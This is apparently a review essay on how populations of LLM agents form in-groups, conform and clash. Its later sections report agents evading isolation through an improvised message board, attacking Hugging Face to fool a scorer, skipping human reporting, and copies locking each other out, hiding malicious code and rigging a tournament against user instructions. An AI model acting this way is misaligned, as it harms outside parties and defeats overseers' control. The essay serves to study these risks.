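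Lee ran this simulation 20 times in each of three conditions for six models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Lee measured bias as an agent's average trust in its own group minus its average trust in the other. When agents couldn't see one another's labels, the average bias stayed within 0.008 of zero. With visible labels, it ranged from 0.014 for OLMo to 0.100 for Qwen3, and it was still growing after 500 turns. In the third condition, agents could cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in ten of their turns. This scarcity did not significantly increase the bias in any model.

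When labels were visible, agents were friendlier to their own group and more often neutral towards the other, but criticism and gossip became no more common. Qwen3 agents, for example, stayed neutral towards outsiders 30 percentage points more often than towards members of their own group. Detecting this bias requires counting who receives each type of action, not just how often each type occurs.

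The trust gaps depend partly on the simulation's rules. Lee calculated that a one-percentage-point difference in how often agents complimented the two groups would add about 0.012 to the bias over 500 turns. Pairs with high mutual trust clustered by label only in Qwen3 and Falcon. In the other four models, the gaps were too small to create clear camps, and agents showed only a slight preference for their own group.

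Lee's other 2026 paper on the subject, *Toward a Social Psychology of AI*, is closer to the original experiments with people. According to Chen (2026) in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, agents in Lee's study were in arbitrary groups and made a single allocation, with nothing to lose by it themselves. The agents favoured their own group, as people do.

Such tests are harder to interpret when a model recognizes the experiment or objects to it. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), gpt-oss-120B sometimes refused to allocate anything. Naming the famous study raised refusals from 14.4% to 23.8% when the groups were supposedly based on a preference for the painters Klee or Kandinsky, but lowered them from 19.4% to 10.0% when the groups were based on a fictional coin flip. Comparing only the allocations the model made could therefore distort estimates of its bias.

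### Copying what the group does

Chen argues that allocation tasks exaggerate the effect of a label when the agent cannot keep any points. Chen tested this on 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models, using populations of eight agents divided into two arbitrary groups. In one version of the task, an agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other group. In the second version, it could also keep points for itself. Favouritism is the number of points given to the agent's own group minus the number given to the other.

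With no earlier interaction, visible labels raised GPT-4.1 mini's favouritism by 6.2 points in the free version but only 1.8 in the costly version. Across the 12 OpenAI models with a clear label effect, the median effect was about 6 points in the free version and about 2 in the costly one.

Experience mattered more when giving points away left the agents with fewer to give or keep. After ten rounds in which the agents divided points among themselves, favouritism was about 3.5 to 8 points higher in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. It also extended to newcomers the agents knew only by their labels. To find out what the agents had learned, Chen gave them invented histories instead of real ones. The table shows the resulting favouritism for five of the models.

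| Model | Each group favours itself | Everyone divides points evenly | The agent's group favours the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.6 | 0.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

The agents mostly copied what they had seen their group do, even when that meant favouring the other group. This is closer to conformity than to the fixed bias that Caticha and colleagues build into their learning model. GPT-6 Astra agents divided points evenly from the start when they interacted with each other, so they had only even divisions to copy. But the same model showed strong favouritism after reading about groups that favoured themselves. Two populations of Astra agents could therefore develop different norms about outsiders if their first members behaved differently. Claude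 Opus 5.5 seems less susceptible, since it hardly copied favouritism towards its own group.

An individual's known past behavior could matter more than its group membership. When a member of the agent's own group had been stingy and an outsider generous, the 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, at least while the labels were hidden. Agents in Leader Election began with no record of one another, which may have made the labels more influential than they would be among agents that had worked together for a long time.

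Once favouritism had developed, it continued after Chen hid the labels, because agents still recognized individuals by name. It almost disappeared when the candidates also received new names. Agents rarely changed groups voluntarily. Chen made 2,304 free offers to switch, and agents from eight of the 15 OpenAI models accepted none of them. But the amount of favouritism depended on the prompt. Rewriting the task in plain prose eliminated the effect of history in GPT-4.1 mini.

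### From choosing allies to changing values

These experiments measure whom agents vote with, trust or reward, not whether labels change how agents weigh considerations such as safety and speed. The closest evidence, from *LLMs Trust Their Own*, concerns factual answers. Models belonged to an arbitrary Group Blue or Group Green and saw seven peers give the same wrong answer. Twelve open-weight models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time when nobody had a label, 16.4% when the peers were in their own group and 4.2% when the peers were in the other group.

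Models were more likely to follow a wrong majority from their own group when one outsider gave the right answer. The rate rose from 16.7% to 21.4%, averaged over groups divided arbitrarily, by model family, and into humans and AI.

Step-by-step reasoning removed most of these effects. For the blue and green groups, the rates became 6.7% without labels, 8.0% with the model's own group and 4.8% with the other group. Agents in Leader Election and Exclusion also reasoned before acting, often at length, but still formed camps. This may be because agents can work out the answer to a factual question by reasoning, but not which of several interchangeable agents should lead. Even on the science questions, Del Giudice and colleagues measured factions by votes for a leader, not by answers.

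It is also unclear how far the results apply to the strongest models. Del Giudice and colleagues' main experiments used open-weight models with 20 to 35 billion parameters, and Lee's models were smaller still. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 showed favouritism in Chen's populations only when they read an invented history. However, *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* found that newer and larger models formed stronger biases about artificial groups that did not differ. When such a model assigns tasks, it may try too few alternatives and judge a whole group by its early results.

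Labels could still lead to different values indirectly. If agents mainly contact others with the same label, each group hears mostly its own arguments, and conformity could move the groups towards different positions. To test this, researchers could give half the copies of one model one arbitrary label and half another, then have them discuss cases that set safety against speed. They would use private choices before and after the discussion to estimate how much weight each agent gives to safety and speed. If labels cause values to diverge, the gap between the two groups should be larger than the gap between random halves of an unlabelled population.

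Researchers could test what sustains such a gap by hiding the labels, then also deleting the conversation history. If hiding the labels closes the gap, the agents were responding to the visible labels. If the gap closes only after researchers delete the history too, the agents were carrying something over from the discussion.

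## Simulated communities with assigned values or mixed models

Instead of only labeling agents, some experiments give them different values, either by writing values into their prompts or by mixing agents that run on different models. These experiments can show whether differences in values last once agents interact, and how those differences affect a community. They can't show that copies of one model would develop different values on their own. Several also include agents that started alike, which allows a comparison.

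### Do assigned values take hold?

Two of these experiments use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. The theory lists ten values, such as benevolence (caring for the people close to you), power, security and tradition. It arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides.

In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) steer agents towards or away from each value with a short prompt. An agent that rejects benevolence, for example, is told that it acts "with indifference toward others' needs". On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 6, GPT-4o's benevolence was 5.48 with no prompt, 5.93 with a prompt for it and 1.21 with a prompt against it. The prompts change what the model reports about itself, but its unprompted score is already close to the top of the scale, so there is much more room to lower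 benevolence than to raise it.

*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) tested whether agents express their assigned values in conversation, which a questionnaire doesn't show. It used 1,238 personas based on respondents to the World Values Survey, which places people on two axes, from traditional to secular and from survival (a focus on economic and physical security) to self-expression. Each persona had a high, middle or low position on each axis, details such as age, religion and occupation, and a randomly chosen way of arguing. Pairs of agents discussed topics such as water limits for farmers. Each agent had about six conversations with different partners and kept summaries of the earlier ones in memory. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then judged the agents' values from the transcripts.

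The researchers ran the simulation separately on each of three models. The table uses their strict measure, which counts an agent as successful only if the judge places it clearly on its assigned side.

| Model | Expressed assigned values in first two conversations | Drifted afterwards | Traditional and survival-oriented at the end (assigned: 10.3%) | Balanced on both axes at the end (assigned: 19.8%) |
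|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% | 18.4% | 13.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% | 37.2% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% | 39.2% | 6.6% |

Few agents drifted, yet the population ended up far from the one the researchers had assigned. Both can be true because drift is the change since an agent's first two conversations, while the distortion of the population is the change from the assigned profiles. With GPT-4o, for instance, 12.8% of all agents were assigned a traditional profile with a middle position on the survival axis, but the judge found them survival-oriented at the end. If they sounded that way from their first conversation on, they count as perfectly stable. The failure in the paper's title is this initial mismatch with the assigned profile.

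Atif and colleagues write that repeated interaction can distort a population's values even when individuals barely drift, but their figures suggest that interaction played a small part in the shift. With GPT-4o, the traditional and survival-oriented group grew by 8.1 percentage points, while only 1.9% of agents drifted. The drift figures are probably somewhat too low because the researchers compared each agent's first two conversations with its whole history, which includes those two. Judging values from a conversation is also subjective, and the researchers treat all the percentages as approximate.

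An instruction to argue persuasively was the strongest predictor of failure, multiplying the odds by about five with GPT-4o. Details about the persona's life also made failure more likely. When the researchers removed them for a sample of 82 agents, GPT-4o's success rate rose to 71%. Agents assigned a clear position on an axis succeeded more often than those assigned a middle position.

All the agents in a run shared one model, and that model's tendencies partly replaced the diversity in the prompts. Some rare combinations of values also became more common, so the agents did not all converge on the same values. In the debates between opposed personas, by contrast, every agent kept its assigned side when it heard from no other agents. A firm view on one policy is probably easier for a model to maintain than a position on two abstract cultural axes.

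### Value diversity and the choice of partners

If agents do adopt their assigned values, those values can affect whom the agents talk to. In *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), every agent ran on Llama 3.1 70B, but their profiles, based on Schwartz's ten values, differed. The researchers generated 84 ethical dilemmas and labelled each with the values at stake. The model wrote a story about how someone resolved each dilemma, a second model removed implausible stories, and the agent then described the values it drew from the story.

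The researchers varied the diversity of values both between and within agents. The agents in a group could share one broad category of values, cover the whole circle, or have no assigned values. An agent's profile could contain one value or two neighbouring ones. Groups had 4, 10 or 30 members. For 25 rounds the agents invited each other to private conversations on any subject, and every five rounds they took a short survey about their values. Each agent then proposed two rules for a community constitution.

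Agents without assigned values formed loose clusters that soon dissolved. Single-value agents formed tight clusters with others who shared their value, with few links between clusters. Two-value agents also clustered, but their overlapping values linked the clusters. For example, an agent that values universalism and benevolence shares benevolence with one that values benevolence and conformity. If the first valued only universalism and the second only conformity, they would share nothing. Shared traits connect agents in the same way in Axelrod's model of culture.

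Huang and colleagues state in their summary that value diversity makes agents' values more stable and that extreme diversity makes them unstable. A plausible reason for the first effect is that an agent in a moderately diverse group meets some agents who support its values and others who make it defend them. In an extremely diverse group, it might find no one who shares its values. This explanation is an inference, and Huang and colleagues publish no survey results for either claim. Their description of group performance, however, suggests that extreme diversity was beneficial, because a combined score for depth of conversation, quality of rules and resilience kept rising up to the most diverse groups, although the gains became smaller.

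The researchers sorted the rules that agents proposed for their constitutions by political philosophy. Nearly 90% of the rules from agents without assigned values were "Rousseauian", emphasizing cooperation and the common good. Among agents with assigned values, that share fell to 80.3%, and 15.7% of the rules were "Lockean", emphasizing individual rights and fair procedure. Agents that valued power or security proposed rules about order and hierarchy more often.

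The agents without assigned values, which come closest to a set of copies, proposed much the same kind of rule. The clusters appeared only after the researchers had made the agents different. The experiment did not test whether those clusters could govern together, because the agents commented briefly on each other's proposals but never voted on them.

### Which values keep a community alive

Disagreement over rules costs these agents nothing. In CIVA, the environment built by Zhang and colleagues, agents can die. A community starts with 25 agents running on GPT-4o and three factories. Each day every agent chooses where to work, and a factory with $n$ workers operates at a fraction of its capacity equal to

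$$\eta(n) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.3(n-6)}}.$$

Six workers produce 50% of capacity, and ten produce 77%. The workers share the output equally. An agent needs about one unit a day, starts with about eight, and dies when it can't meet that need. The factories have a combined capacity of 25 units but never quite reach it, so the community can't sustain 25 agents indefinitely. Agents can talk, give each other resources, or attack. Richer attackers are more likely to succeed, and a successful attack kills the victim and transfers its resources.

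The main outcome is the average population over the run, as a share of the starting population. When every agent received the same value prompt, communities that rejected benevolence or security soon collapsed, while communities that embraced them were stable. Embracing power or stimulation (a taste for excitement and novelty) kept the population low. Prompts about conformity had almost no effect.

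The researchers measured how fragile a community was by estimating the population size at which a healthy community settles and the lower size below which it tends to keep shrinking. The difference between these sizes is roughly the number of agents a community can lose and still recover.

| Prompt given to every agent | Agents the community can lose before it tips |
|---|---|
| Reject tradition | 21.4 |
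| No value prompt | 19.0 |
| Reject power | 11.2 |
| Reject benevolence | 5.4 |

Embracing power kept the population low, and rejecting it made communities more fragile. Embracing tradition raised an index of cooperation from 0.9 to 1.0 and an index of equality from 0.5 to 0.7, but it lowered the population.

Each of these communities used one model with one value prompt, so its members started out nearly identical. Even if two communities had the same values, bad luck could push one below the tipping level and leave the other above it, in which case the first would tend to collapse while the second recovered.

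Another set of runs varied the share of agents that received the prompt. Each community started with 15 agents, of which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% had the prompt. Outcomes often changed abruptly between two levels. For example, the average population was nearly twice as high when all agents embraced benevolence as when 75% did. It is uncertain where these jumps occur, because each level had only three runs and the paper puts the jump for rejecting benevolence at about 25% in one place and about 50% in another. The runs also measured survival rather than persuasion, and an agent that rejects benevolence can ruin a community by attacking its members without changing anyone's values.

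The prompts limit what the experiment shows about values, because telling an agent to disregard others' well-being is close to telling it to let the community fail. The very unequal effects of similarly strong prompts are more informative, as is the broadly similar pattern that a Mistral model produced. Agents that embraced benevolence also showed more sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement), one of the side effects that a developer might not expect. The correlation across runs was 0.79.

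### Five worlds with different models

Choosing a model also sets an agent's values, though less directly than a prompt does. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) placed ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. Four towns each ran on a single model, and the fifth had three Grok agents, three Gemini agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. The towns had the same ten roles and the same rules. Agents had more than 120 tools, which they could use to publish posts, propose laws, pay each other, steal, punch or burn down buildings. An agent died if its energy ran out, and restoring energy cost credits.

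The table gives the results of one run per world. Crimes are punches, thefts and arson, and lies are statements that the researchers confirmed were false by checking the simulation's records. The crime rate for the mixed world is calculated from the published counts and rates.

| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes per 100 actions | Articles added to the constitution | Confirmed lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
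| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3 | 12 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | about 1.4 | 15 | 12 |

All the Grok agents died within the first week, after repeated chains of retaliation. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes but didn't cooperate either. They never voted, so they can't have died by a town vote, which leaves running out of energy as the cause of death. The Claude world had no crime but the most lies, nearly all from agents falsely claiming to have no credits left.

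Claude agents also seemed to agree on almost everything, casting 98% of their 332 votes in favour of proposals. This probably overstates their agreement. A proposal passed automatically once seven of the ten agents, counting its author, supported it, so the remaining three may never have voted. The average of 5.7 votes per proposal fits this explanation.

Akkil and colleagues ran each world several times and report that its general character stayed the same. If so, populations that started out alike developed in similar ways, and the large differences between the worlds came from the models. However, they publish figures for only one run of each world, so nobody else can check how consistent the outcomes were.

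The design also encouraged conflict. The prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to gain influence, but also described physical violence as criminal. One role, the "conflict mediator", had instructions to manufacture conflict. The crime rates therefore partly reflect how each model handled contradictory instructions. All six authors work for Emergence AI, which built the platform and has a commercial interest in showing that long simulations reveal problems that ordinary tests miss.

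### The same model in different company

The mixed world lets us compare how a model's agents behave among their own kind and among others.

| Model | Crimes per 100 actions in its own world | Crimes per 100 actions in the mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.04 |

Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift and conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. Norms are only one possible explanation for the large drop in Grok's crimes. Grok's roles also changed. It played all ten roles in its own world, but in the mixed world it played a scientist, a designer of new tools and an intelligence specialist, while Gemini played the conflict mediator. A fair test would compare the same three roles in both worlds. Fights also depend on whether the other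 agent hits back. In the first recorded fight in the Grok world, the intelligence specialist and the conflict mediator punched each other. A Grok agent may commit fewer crimes among agents that don't retaliate, even if its values are the same.

The evidence that living with other models made Claude agents behave worse is weaker. One agent, Kade, committed all three of their crimes. On the tenth day, after a Gemini agent called Flora had burned Kade's home and the library twice, Kade threatened Flora and stole from it twice. In the Claude world, the agent with the same role committed no crimes in 1,826 actions. Kade took 4,122 actions, so at the same rate an agent would commit about 1.3 crimes in 1,826 actions, and would commit none about a quarter of the time. The difference could easily be due to chance. It could also reflect a willingness to retaliate that Claude agents already had, since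 nobody in the Claude world burned down anyone's home.

Agents on the same model differed at least as strikingly. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the mixed world's 237 crimes, while the third Gemini agent committed three. The third was the conflict mediator, so the instructions to cause conflict don't explain the gap. The three shared a model and a town but had different roles and then different experiences, and one run can't separate the effects of roles and experiences. The counts are also rough, since the paper attributes 28 acts of arson to Flora in one place and 56 in another.

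The two Claude agents came closest to forming a faction. They built on each other's posts in what amounted to a small research programme, which was still going on the twelfth day. By then several of the other agents were dead, so it is hard to tell whether each preferred working with another Claude agent or lacked alternatives.

### A year on a social network for agents

Chirper.ai is a social network like X on which every account is an AI agent. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analysed 7 million English posts by 32,000 agents from April 2023 to May 2024. The agents decided for themselves what to post and whom to follow. They started out different because people wrote most of their backstories and the platform ran them on a pool of different models, as *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) explains.

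The agents showed clear homophily. Judged by the content of their posts, the accounts an agent followed were on average 1.91 times as similar to it as the accounts it didn't follow. The similarity between connected agents also increased about sixfold over a year, while agents' posts came to resemble their backstories less. An agent's neighbours helped only a little in predicting its opinions. A small model given only the backstories correctly predicted whether an agent leaned liberal or conservative 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the neighbours' posts and opinions raised this to 68%.

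The evidence of political polarization is weaker than it looks. Hashemi and Macy identified 1,678 agents with a clear liberal leaning and 310 with a clear conservative one. On a scale from 0 (balanced) to 1 (one-sided) for the accounts each agent follows, the network scored 0.78, compared with 0.33–0.42 for people. But 84% of these agents were liberal, so the score would have been about 0.69 even if they had all followed one another at random. Another measure, assortativity, corrects for group size. It is 0 when agents connect without regard to politics and 1 when the two sides are completely separate. The agents scored 0.13 and people 0.58, so the agents' political camps were much less separate than people's.

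Opinions about humans looked more divided. When the researchers averaged the stance of each agent's posts about humans, most agents fell near either the hostile or the friendly extreme. Some of this division may come from the averaging, because an agent with only one such post can only score −1, 0 or 1. The most extreme position also had few supporters. The hashtag #KillAllHumans involved 91 agents, compared with 1,833 for #AIRights.

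The 4,805 accounts with no backstory come closest to having started out alike. They too grew more similar to their neighbours over time, so the effect doesn't depend on what people wrote in the profiles. The researchers call their study descriptive and don't claim that neighbours caused the change. Over the same year, the agents' posts also became easier for a detector to recognize as machine-written, so the cause could instead be that all the agents were drifting towards one style, regardless of whom they followed.

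## Shared goals and open conflict among agents with separate tasks

Developers built the simulated towns and Chirper.ai so that agents would interact, but in July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found each other, and hundreds of them joined an attack on another company. A month later, Anthropic reported that three copies of one model sabotaged each other when they had incompatible instructions. The outcomes differed even though, in each case, the agents had separate tasks and all or most of them shared a model.

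### How isolated agents found each other

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own closed environment.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did up to July 13. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

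Many of the tasks were impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. Agents that got stuck searched their surroundings for another way to pass. They all downloaded software from the same repository, and some noticed traces of other agents there.

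On the evening of July 8, one agent asked for help by writing its request as the name of a new folder in the repository. Other agents found the folder and replied in the same way. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on this improvised message board. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

In a separate technical report, OpenAI traces this behaviour to training. Its models learn to delegate work and exchange information through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases, agents that lacked the tool improvised their own channels, and training reinforced the habit. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common. The agents were therefore probably inclined to cooperate before they used the message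 board, which fits Hubinger's expectation that similar training produces similar flaws.

### Coordinators and rules

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder gave it a file of notes, and the new agent became the main coordinator. It handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments to other agents. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to this coordinator.

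The agents also developed rules for sharing resources. They used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone and VETO to block a proposal, and an "owner" was responsible for a particular file or job. In one case, a file disappeared and its owner didn't respond. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could upload it. It announced a countdown, received no veto and uploaded the copy. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. The rules worked less well when another agent invited vetoes on a risky proposal, waited about 40 seconds and went ahead.

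Some rules spread among the agents as conventions. The first agent to set up a personal mailbox never received a message in it. About five hours later, another agent independently had the same idea, and this time others copied it. By July 13, about 19,500 messages had used mailboxes. Agents also began to sign messages cryptographically after one of them accidentally impersonated another. A later group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted signing from the messages they found there, so the norm passed to them through shared memory.

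It is unclear how much the group depended on its coordinators. The eleven most important coordinators of the attack had all stopped running by early July 12, and attack-related activity then fell sharply. But many ordinary agents stopped at the same time, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. The attack had also produced little of use to the agents.

### Risking a task for the group

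Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the others. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could not observe how the automated scorer worked, but it could leave behind a small program that reported to the board during scoring. The program could make the agent fail and would benefit only the others, yet several agents volunteered. The agent that first proposed the idea also prepared a program, but decided the risk was too high and deleted it minutes before submitting.

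The main coordinator also assigned recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run dangerous experiments. One agent promised to disable the program it had to break into, which would almost certainly make it fail its task, but then tried to delay the experiment by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that its own score was already lost and the result would help hundreds. The reluctant agent reasoned that "continuity and fairness says go" and seems to have agreed, although Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

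Agents that made these sacrifices often gave up less than it appears. The agents had worked out how to calculate the flag without breaking into anything, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any agent that had seen the flag this way. An agent that considered itself "poisoned" thought it had little left to lose.

The behaviour doesn't clearly support either view of what an agent identifies with. The agents chose individual names and worried about impersonation, as one would expect if each identified with its own history. But they also called each other peers and a collective, and some gave up their own runs for agents they had known for a few hours.

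### How separate tasks became one project

Because of the supposed transcript check, agents with different tasks needed the same thing, a way to fool the scorer, and a method that worked for one would work for many. This led to several large projects, and on July 10 and 11 one of them turned into an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents hoped to find information there about how the scorer worked.

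About 700 agents took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues examined 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, and found that over 90% of them joined, though some only briefly. At the height of the attack, about 60% of the board's traffic was about it.

An AI classifier then labelled the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and it could give an agent more than one label. Wijk and colleagues did not check the labels in detail.

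| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

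If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined because they expected the attack to help with their own task, and relatively few joined out of loyalty or because they were ordered to. Their interests didn't conflict, because one agent's pass took nothing away from another's. Johnson's agents, by contrast, competed for a resource that could not serve them all.

Self-interest does not explain all of the agents' behavior, though. Agents freely shared discoveries that brought them no benefit, and Wijk and colleagues did not notice any trying to free-ride on others' work. Explicit trades were rare. OpenAI also found that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting whatever might be useful to the group.

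The belief that united the agents was false. OpenAI's version of the test never checked the transcripts, so any agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated. The agents had reasonably guessed that there was a check from the published description of ExploitGym, but the guess spread through the board as fact. Hundreds of agents then spent days dealing with a check that didn't exist.

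### Conflicts and objections

The agents came into conflict, mostly over shared equipment. Some ignored requests to pause and blocked the queue for others. One agent found that someone had changed its files despite a HOLD, and concluded that whoever did it was either reckless or malicious. These disputes don't amount to factions, because the agents had the same goal.

Agents rarely disagreed about whether to take part in the attack. Many recognized that it lay outside their task, and some called it unethical, but most carried on. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another paused because nobody had authorized it to harm a real company, but when a peer wrote GO on the board and set a six-minute deadline, it treated this as authorization. Agents in the conformity experiments copied their peers' answers, while these agents seem to have treated their peers' behaviour,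 or a peer's order, as permission.

A few agents refused. Wijk and colleagues quote one that recognized malicious activity and decided to avoid it, and OpenAI quotes others that "walked away". Another agent decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's servers but kept using stolen credentials. The published reasoning doesn't explain why these agents set these limits when most others did not.

Most of the published refusals come from the agents' private reasoning, which other agents could not read. This may be one reason dissent did not spread, since an agent that leaves without posting anything has no influence on those that stay. A public objection could change what another agent did. One agent considered emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, but worried that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system). It asked the board for consent or a veto,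 and dropped the plan when another agent vetoed it. The agent that vetoed it had itself taken part in the attack, having found the stolen credentials and discovered a way into Hugging Face's systems.

The veto applied to one tactic, and nobody succeeded in applying the same rule to the whole project. If an agent had called for a VETO on the entire attack early on, some of the others might have obeyed, because they took such rules seriously. But they might also have ignored it, as they ignored some requests to pause.

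### Why nobody told a human

A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. One decided that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task, another noted that it had no user to notify, and a third thought it had no way to report anything externally. None of them looked for a way to report. Some agents instead raised their concerns on the message board, as if the group were the proper authority. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports no current evidence that any agent tried to report the swarm or stop it. However, OpenAI mentions agents that took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data.

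Dissent may have been somewhat more common than these figures suggest. The transcripts came from searches for agents that had used the board or shown signs of the intrusion, and the group of 533 probably leaves out agents that looked at the board and soon left. The investigators also had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, because a single one could be millions of tokens long. These AI investigators ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and warn that it may have exaggerated how well they coordinated. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published account.

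Despite these reservations, the main danger in July came from agreement among the agents. They had a common goal, a way to share discoveries and almost no internal opposition. Together they reached milestones that Wijk and colleagues think even long-running agents of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. If the agents had split into camps, there might have been more open objections, or at least some agents with a reason to expose the others.

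### Three copies with incompatible instructions

Agents with separate tasks can also get in each other's way. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment meant to reproduce a kind of conflict the company had seen in real use. Three copies of one model each had to rewrite the same Python server software in a different language, such as Rust or TypeScript. Each copy worked from its own computer on a shared fourth one, and at first none of them knew that the others existed.

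Each run, or episode, lasted four hours, and there were 120 episodes per model. Anthropic sorted the results into four outcomes:

- **Force:** one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out, for example by disabling their accounts.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent refused to go on.
- **Truce:** all three agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- **Unsettled:** the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

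Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in about 118 of 120 episodes (98%). Most episodes with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Episodes with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly ended within two hours, while the older models left dozens unresolved.

The copies had the same parameters, so the conflict did not come from different values. Swapping the Rust and TypeScript instructions would presumably have made the agents swap sides. An observer who estimated the agents' value weights from their behaviour could easily get this wrong, because an agent that fights to keep its Rust version looks as if it cares about Rust when it is only following its instructions.

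In the 2020 debate about homogeneity, a commenter expected copies in this position to come into conflict, and Hubinger thought they could probably cooperate. The older models mostly came into conflict, as the commenter expected. Mythos 5 agents nearly always ended up cooperating, though not always from the start.

### From suspicion to truce

With every model, the conflict began when an agent found that something kept undoing its work and quickly assumed that others were obstructing it on purpose. It then protected its own version and attacked theirs. Agents wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' processes, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to have its Rust version identify itself as the TypeScript one so that a rival's monitoring program would leave it alone.

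The agents that reached a truce did so after realizing that their opponents had instructions that conflicted with their own and weren't hostile. They left each other messages in files and in the notes attached to code changes. In many of these episodes, they apologized, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a human to decide. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity. I behaved badly".

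Caticha and colleagues' learning rule cannot represent an explanation such as "it was told to do this", which can restore trust even while the disagreement remains. Language models can use such explanations, so the rule may in this respect overstate how prone they are to division. But the older models often failed to use them, and Anthropic attributes those models' worst behaviour to a recurring inability to consider the other agents' goals.

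The 98% figure covers only how the conflicts ended. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force, then restored the others' access and agreed to a truce. Anthropic points out that more capable models can also take forceful action more quickly. If a real system had been running on the shared computer, it might have been damaged before the truce.

A truce among agents may also not be what their users want. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents organized a tournament to find out which programming language performed best. The Rust agent looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught choosing them for that reason. It won, and the other two agents abandoned their users' instructions. The agents settled the question among themselves, though they could have referred it to a human.

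The experiment tested only one kind of conflict and only Claude models. It had no control in which all three copies received the same instructions. Those copies might still have clashed, since OpenAI's agents overwrote each other's work even though they shared a goal.

### Why copies act alike

Anthropic observes that agents often make the same choice in situations where people would make many different ones. If agents run on the same model with the same tools, only their contexts distinguish them, and similar contexts lead to similar actions. In one experiment, 30 copies of a model started building a game at the same time, and each could name its own branch (a separate line of work on the code). Eighteen chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

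The same tendency can overload a shared system. In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity, with no other way to coordinate. They all tried to get their own jobs through by sending requests up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Nobody had given these agents conflicting values or told them to compete aggressively. Each chose a strategy that might have worked if the others had chosen a different one.

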